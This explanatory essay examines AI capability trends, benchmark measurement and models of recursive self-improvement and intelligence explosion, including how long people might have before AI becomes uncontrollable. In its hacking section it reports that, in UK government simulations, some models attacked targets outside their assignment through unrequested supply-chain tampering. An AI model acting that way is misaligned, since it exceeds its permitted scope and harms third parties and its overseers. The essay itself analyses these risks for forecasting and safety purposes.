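Training runs and improvements in researchers' methods happen on very different timescales. If a developer tests a new system only before and after training, the system can go from helpless to superhuman between the two tests. But its lead over the best earlier system, and over people who can use that earlier system, may still be modest.

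### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts also studied how often other technologies have made sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it put the technology. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years.

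The researchers examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They found that 63 events caused 88 sudden jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten of those events caused a jump of more than a century of progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

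Of the 38 trends, 12 contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. This share overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate of 4 technologies in 50. It found that 12 of the 50 seemed to have made a big jump, and assumes that a closer look would confirm a third of those.

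AI Impacts examined two AI trends, and neither had a sudden jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where a program called AlexNet had a famous sudden success in 2012, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

One of the large jumps happened even though the technology behind it improved gradually. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first crossed it without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but those gains affected the record for crossing time only when planes could fly about 1,600 miles, and then all at once. An AI system could similarly improve at every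 part of a hard task for years and still fail it until its weakest skill was good enough.

### Tasks that take people longer and longer

All of these studies date from 2020 or earlier, before language models could do much professional work. The best-known measure of their ability to do such work is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled professionals do most of its tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

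GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

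The best models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model succeeds at almost every task, METR has too few failures to tell at what task length its success rate falls to 50 percent.

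The estimates were uncertain even before that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is almost two doublings above the bottom, which is at least half a year of progress. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and about 3.5 hours on the second. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had raised recent values by as much as a quarter. The page's log of new measurements still ended in May when Metavert checked it on 6 October, so the series can't show whether progress has sped up since May.

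A long horizon also doesn't mean a model can do a professional's whole job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. The people METR timed had no more background than a new employee would. Models do worse on messier tasks, and on the same tasks when a person judges the overall quality of the result.

Even so, AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity has a weakness when progress is this fast. If horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about a billion. A new model would have to beat the trend by that factor to count as even a ten-year discontinuity, so AI could surpass people very quickly without any discontinuity.

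### A steady rise on a broad index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

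In the earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 to 15 points a year. It also found that METR's horizons began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. For *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI tested four measures, including METR's horizons and a separate index of mathematics scores. Much of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, so the pace may have changed less in other fields.

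OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on this index in September 2024, when the older pace of 6 points a year would have given about 131.4. By AI Impacts' method, it arrived less than a year early, far short of a ten-year discontinuity. The faster pace that followed matters more, since it adds another 8 points every year.

Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, projects a score of 165.3 (margin of error 162 to 170.8) for 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch later gave Astra 167, which is within the margin of error and about six weeks ahead of the line. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only two months older.

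### How a score can leap while ability rises smoothly

The scores can differ this much because a test score is a poor measure of the size of a gap in ability. An alternative is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. It is 0 at a score of 50 percent, about −3 at 5 percent and about +3 at 95 percent. Elo ratings work the same way, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

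Suppose a model's log-odds on some test start at −3 and rise by a steady 0.5 a month. Measured every two months, its score is 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. The score rises 7 points in the first two months and 23 points in the two months before it reaches 50. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think progress had suddenly sped up and then stalled.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best Tier 4 score was about 5 percent when the level came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. The best score in May 2026 was 48 percent.

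| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | −2.94 | |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.71 | 0.95 |

The leap also appears in the log-odds, which rose more than three times as fast after May as before. But Epoch replaced the problems in June 2026. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the update dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50.

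A model can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong. If, in an extreme case, 42 percent of the old Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, even a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent. The 5 percent score would then be 8.6 percent of the sound problems, and the 48 percent score would be 83 percent. On those figures, the log-odds would have risen by 0.39 a month before May and 0.53 a month afterwards, a much smaller acceleration.

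Scores near 100 percent are also very sensitive to luck. On a set of 43 problems, 97.6 percent means about one failure. With two failures, the score would have been 95.3 percent, and the log-odds would have risen from the original May score by 0.78 a month instead of 0.95. With no failures, the log-odds would have been infinite. If we correct for the extreme case and also assume one more failure, the log-odds rise by 0.39 a month before May and 0.36 after it, so the acceleration disappears.

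The real share of impossible problems was probably lower, so mathematical ability may well have risen faster after May, but these three scores aren't enough to tell how much faster. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, so this test can't measure further progress either.

AI's hacking ability may also be improving unusually fast. The UK AI Security Institute's results in May were above the earlier trend. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assignment by tampering with software that the targets relied on. With OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs and Astra did so in 29.2 percent. The log-odds rose by 1.8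 between these models, which were released two months apart. Nobody had asked for the attack, so the result reflects the models' tendency to break rules as well as their skill.

### Skill and learning efficiency

AI has usually taken years or decades to cross the range of human ability in a skill, and its recent progress on broad measures has been fast but fairly steady. A gap on a particular task can still open within a few months, as it did on the hardest mathematics problems. If a gap opened that quickly on a dangerous task, people would get little warning from a broad measure that rises steadily.

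This is a record of skill, however, and skill can grow quickly without efficient learning, as AlphaZero's did. A person improves far more in their first thousand games than a program like AlphaZero does.

One participant in the dispute over Yudkowsky's diagram thinks language models crossed the range of human ability slowly because they learn inefficiently. On this view, a huge store of knowledge can make up for mediocre learning, but skill grows more slowly with extra knowledge than with better learning. If so, the pace so far reflects how quickly developers could add data and computing power. A system that learned better than people might improve much faster, or might spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

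The measurements provide some indirect evidence about learning efficiency. Suppose a developer discovered how to train a model of the same quality on a tenth of the data. It would probably use the method to train a better model on the same amount of data as before, and the index would rise. The index wouldn't change if the developer used the method only to save money. Since the index has stayed close to a straight line for two years, a sudden, very large gain in learning efficiency during that time seems unlikely. Small gains could easily be part of the steady rise.

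Nobody has measured learning efficiency itself over a long period. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but its results go back only to March 2026. To track a gap in learning, researchers would have to give people and successive AI systems the same small amount of evidence about something new to all of them, and repeat the comparison for years with fresh material.

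## Whether further gains would be gradual or explosive

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. AI systems now do a growing share of it. If better systems build still better ones, past trends may be a poor guide to how fast further gains will come.

People debating whether gains would be gradual or explosive often confuse the claims that progress is fast, that it is discontinuous, and that it feeds itself. Each can be true without the others. AI could improve very fast because companies buy more chips every year, even if it contributed nothing to its own development. A single human idea could cause a discontinuity. And AI could feed its own progress so weakly that nobody would notice for years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that progress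 feeds itself.

The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because people use it in different ways. According to METR (2026), some use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without human help. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the first sense.

### Bostrom's relation and a series of doublings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

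rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimisation power doesn't depend on the system's ability if people do all the work, but it grows as the system improves if the system does most of the work itself.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out two cases. If recalcitrance stays constant while optimisation power grows in proportion to ability, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to ability, a system that is twice as able faces a problem that is twice as hard, so its ability rises by the same amount each year. Bostrom's relation allows both results, and he gives no units for measuring any of its terms.

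With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In an intelligence explosion, the doublings get shorter. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

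| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 5 doublings (32 times the ability) | Time for 10 (about 1,000 times) | Time for 20 (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 months | 39 months | Just under 40 months |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 7 years | 26 years | 187 years |

No real system could finish infinitely many doublings. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the acceleration would probably end in practice because the time needed for each improvement can't shrink to zero. Each time, a system has to help design its successor, someone has to train the successor, and the successor has to start work on the next design.

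Suppose each doubling requires a new training run of at least three months. With a ratio of 0.7, the doubling time would reach that limit after the fourth doubling. Ability would then double every three months, and after 40 months it would have risen about 128-fold instead of becoming infinite. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new system multiplied ability by more than the last one did. For example, ability could go from 2 units to 4, then 16, then 256, with three months between systems. Ord points out that many models overlook this kind of growth, which keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite.

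### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Yudkowsky expects each doubling to take less time than the one before. In a 1996 essay, he imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they are improving. If it takes them two years of work to double the computers' speed, they can do the next two years of work in one year, and the two after that in six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the previous one (a ratio of 0.5), all the doublings finish within four years.

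*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) added an argument from evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and they evolved without ever greater selection pressure, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. The paper concluded that modest improvements to a mind can have enormous practical effects.

The usual objection to explosive gains is that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty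 of the research. This comparison overstates Yudkowsky's case, because the effort includes money for equipment as well as researchers' time, and AI researchers would still have to wait for someone to build the chip factories.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could pull far ahead of all the others. He thinks intelligence comes from many small tools and a lot of knowledge, rather than a few deep insights. Companies copy, buy and sell these tools and knowledge, so each company gets most of its improvements from the rest of the world. Hanson still thinks overall growth could be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he suggested that the world economy might one day double every week to every month.

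A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible fits his description of innovation. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of only 4.4 percent each. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work.

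But sharing innovations doesn't prevent an explosion. Burtsev's model gives improvements in AI a reproduction number, like that of a disease. Suppose an improvement makes research 12 percent more productive but makes the remaining problems 10 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 12/10, or 1.2, so each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If the number is below 1, the gains fade away.

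Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 alone, but each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.5 improvements at the other. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. So even if Hanson is right that no company would leave its rivals behind, the companies as a group could still pull ahead of ordinary people.

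### Whether weaker versions would come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world within a few years once it is advanced enough, but with plenty of visible change before that. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one where world economic output doubles in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

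His main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely useful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is also very useful. Many developers are looking for improvements, so they probably won't overlook a large and easy one for long. He doesn't think the leap from chimpanzees to people is a good counterexample, because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science, while developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

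A slightly worse system can be much less useful, though, like a plane that can't quite cross the Atlantic. Developers might also keep their best systems to themselves, or laws might delay the use of those systems, so the economy might change little before AI becomes dangerous.

Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will probably come from a new learning algorithm that works more like the human brain, rather than from the gradual improvement of language models. Language models can be useful long before they match people because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so early versions would be much worse than language models and attract little attention.

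Byrnes guesses that once the algorithm worked well enough to look impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that within a year. He also thinks the algorithm would need little computing power, so they wouldn't have to wait for new data centres. This jump doesn't require AI to improve itself, so evidence against self-improvement wouldn't rule it out.

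New methods have usually taken much longer to mature. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 six years later. Byrnes can reply that much of the delay came from building bigger computers, which his algorithm wouldn't need. But nobody has found this algorithm, so nobody can check how much computing it needs or how fast it would improve. The longer it takes to find, the more language models may improve in the meantime, which would shrink its lead over existing AI.

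### Whether a learner can improve without more data

Benthall's argument against an explosion comes from Bayes' theorem. He argues that a system can't become more intelligent without getting better at prediction, and he lists four ways to do that:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without evidence.
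- It can get better data, which has no upper bound, but it has to interact with the world to collect it.

He concludes that a system can't improve very far just by rewriting its own software. But an intermediate learner is by definition far below the limit on accuracy, so that limit wouldn't stop it from improving.

The prior is also easier to improve than Benthall suggests. An AI researcher could build 100 possible successors, train them all on the same existing data and keep the one that learned best. That successor would start with a better prior, chosen using evidence. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

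His point about data is stronger, but it applies to some subjects more than others. An AI system that works on AI can produce its own data by changing a program, running it and seeing the result, while one that works on biology usually has to wait for living things to grow. Progress could therefore be explosive in programming, mathematics and AI research but much slower in medicine.

### Whether better software would be enough

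Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, and several colleagues have studied whether better software could cause explosive AI progress without any more chips. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. Its more than 20 authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper uses a number, r, that is roughly how many times software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much of it. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because software improves faster than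 research gets harder, and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain, and for two of the areas the margin of error includes values below 1. Using averages from these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

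This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord says it should at most double the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If we apply his limit and keep r the same, each doubling still takes less time than the one before, about 82 percent as long, but the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

The calculation also ignores limits on computing power, which could change the result completely. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. But those researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, each would have a ten-thousandth as much for experiments.

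Researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models, but only if the results carry over to large ones. Some important improvements barely help small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the level that the available computers can exploit. Beyond that level, further improvements to algorithms don't help until there are more chips. But developers may have found mostly improvements that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for other kinds, though the available data can't settle whether they would find them.

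Tasks that AI can't do are another limit on further gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between an AI that can do more kinds of research task and one that does the same tasks with less computing power. Using less computing power for the same tasks eventually stops speeding up research, because the research still has to wait for the work that only humans can do.

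Most of these models also describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which Ord says isn't really an intelligence explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) similarly distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. A company could end up with a billion AI researchers that each still needed a thousand examples to learn what a person learns from one. The models don't predict whether, or how soon, those researchers would produce an intermediate learner.

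### How much AI research AI already does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began to copy short pieces from chatbots. By 2025, AI agents could write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. This share rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. These estimates are less reliable because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Despite the rise, Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

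These two findings are compatible. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and AI does 26 of them instantly. People still need 74 hours, so the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 50 of the hours to double the speed, and 90 to make the project go ten times as fast. If AI's share rises steadily, progress may therefore speed up only a little for a long time and then very suddenly. But the speed-up will stay at tenfold for as long as people have to do the last ten hours of work, which could be years.

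Anthropic's other figures also show that activity can grow faster than progress. Its engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but its staff estimated that Claude made them only about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably an overestimate.

They use the fourfold figure to test whether progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch's index of AI ability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so the feedback was too weak to meet the 15 percent threshold.

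This is an average, however, and recent points may have added more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the sixteen points, each of them added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if nothing else changed. They think the returns are rising, and METR says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

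The evidence on the quality of AI's research is also mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with people's decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. If he is right, AI may be taking over more of the routine work without getting much better at the work that limits the pace of research.

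Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters 8 percent, that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't lead to explosive gains, though he considers them a credible possibility (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

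### Whether inefficient learners could invent efficient learning

AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how AI can learn from little data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this, and leaves the answer for a later article.

An inefficient process can produce an efficient learner, as evolution did when it produced people. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, but AI researchers could run experiments much faster. They could also measure success easily, by training two small models on the same limited text and checking which one learned more.

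On the other hand, an AI system that needs many examples to learn a skill would have few examples of major discoveries to learn from. Researchers make thousands of small improvements, but they have discovered only a handful of ideas as important as the transformer. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit, the easy improvements. In METR's test on the training contest, six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve a program that people had already optimised heavily, and they made only small contributions.

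In one scenario that Cunningham and colleagues consider, AI agents keep improving benchmark scores without ever finding a way to learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. In the other, they discover such a method while trying to improve those scores, and rapid progress in a few fields then spreads to many others. Today's kind of AI could probably find the method if it requires only many small improvements, as Hanson's view suggests, but there is much less reason to be confident of this if it requires an algorithm as different as the one Byrnes expects.

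### How long people would have

No AI system can become an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so in a strict sense AI could stay in the intermediate range forever. People's safety depends on how long AI would take to go from learning slightly better than the best people to learning so much better that people could no longer control it. None of these writers gives a forecast in exactly those terms, but their views imply very different timescales.

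| View | Likely time from slightly better than people to far better | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Hours to months | Little or none |
| Byrnes | Months | Little, because early versions look unimpressive |
| Chan and colleagues, if r stays above 1 | One or two years | Faster progress inside AI companies |
| Christiano | A few years | Large changes in the economy |
| Hanson | Depends on the whole economy's pace | Many companies advancing together |
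| Benthall | As long as it takes to collect the data | Visible efforts to get more data and hardware |

How long people have before AI becomes uncontrollable also depends on when the feedback starts. Suppose they lose control once AI learns 32 times as efficiently as the best people, which is five doublings. Suppose also that the first doubling after the feedback starts takes 12 months, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the feedback starts when AI matches the best people, they have 33 months. If it starts when AI is still five doublings below them, AI is improving much faster by the time it catches up, and they have less than six months from then, though they would have seen AI speed up for almost three years before that.

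People can use this time only if they see the intermediate systems. Ord warns that if each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society may have no chance to learn from the harm moderately powerful systems do. Detecting problems slowly would make this worse. If ability doubled every month and a developer took three months to notice a problem, its newest system would be eight times as capable as the one that caused it.

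Public test scores may not give the earliest warning, because AI progress can become self-reinforcing before it visibly speeds up. Detecting this would require measuring how much each new model adds to the productivity of AI research and comparing that with how much harder the research is getting. Most of the necessary data is available only to AI companies, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring them to report it.
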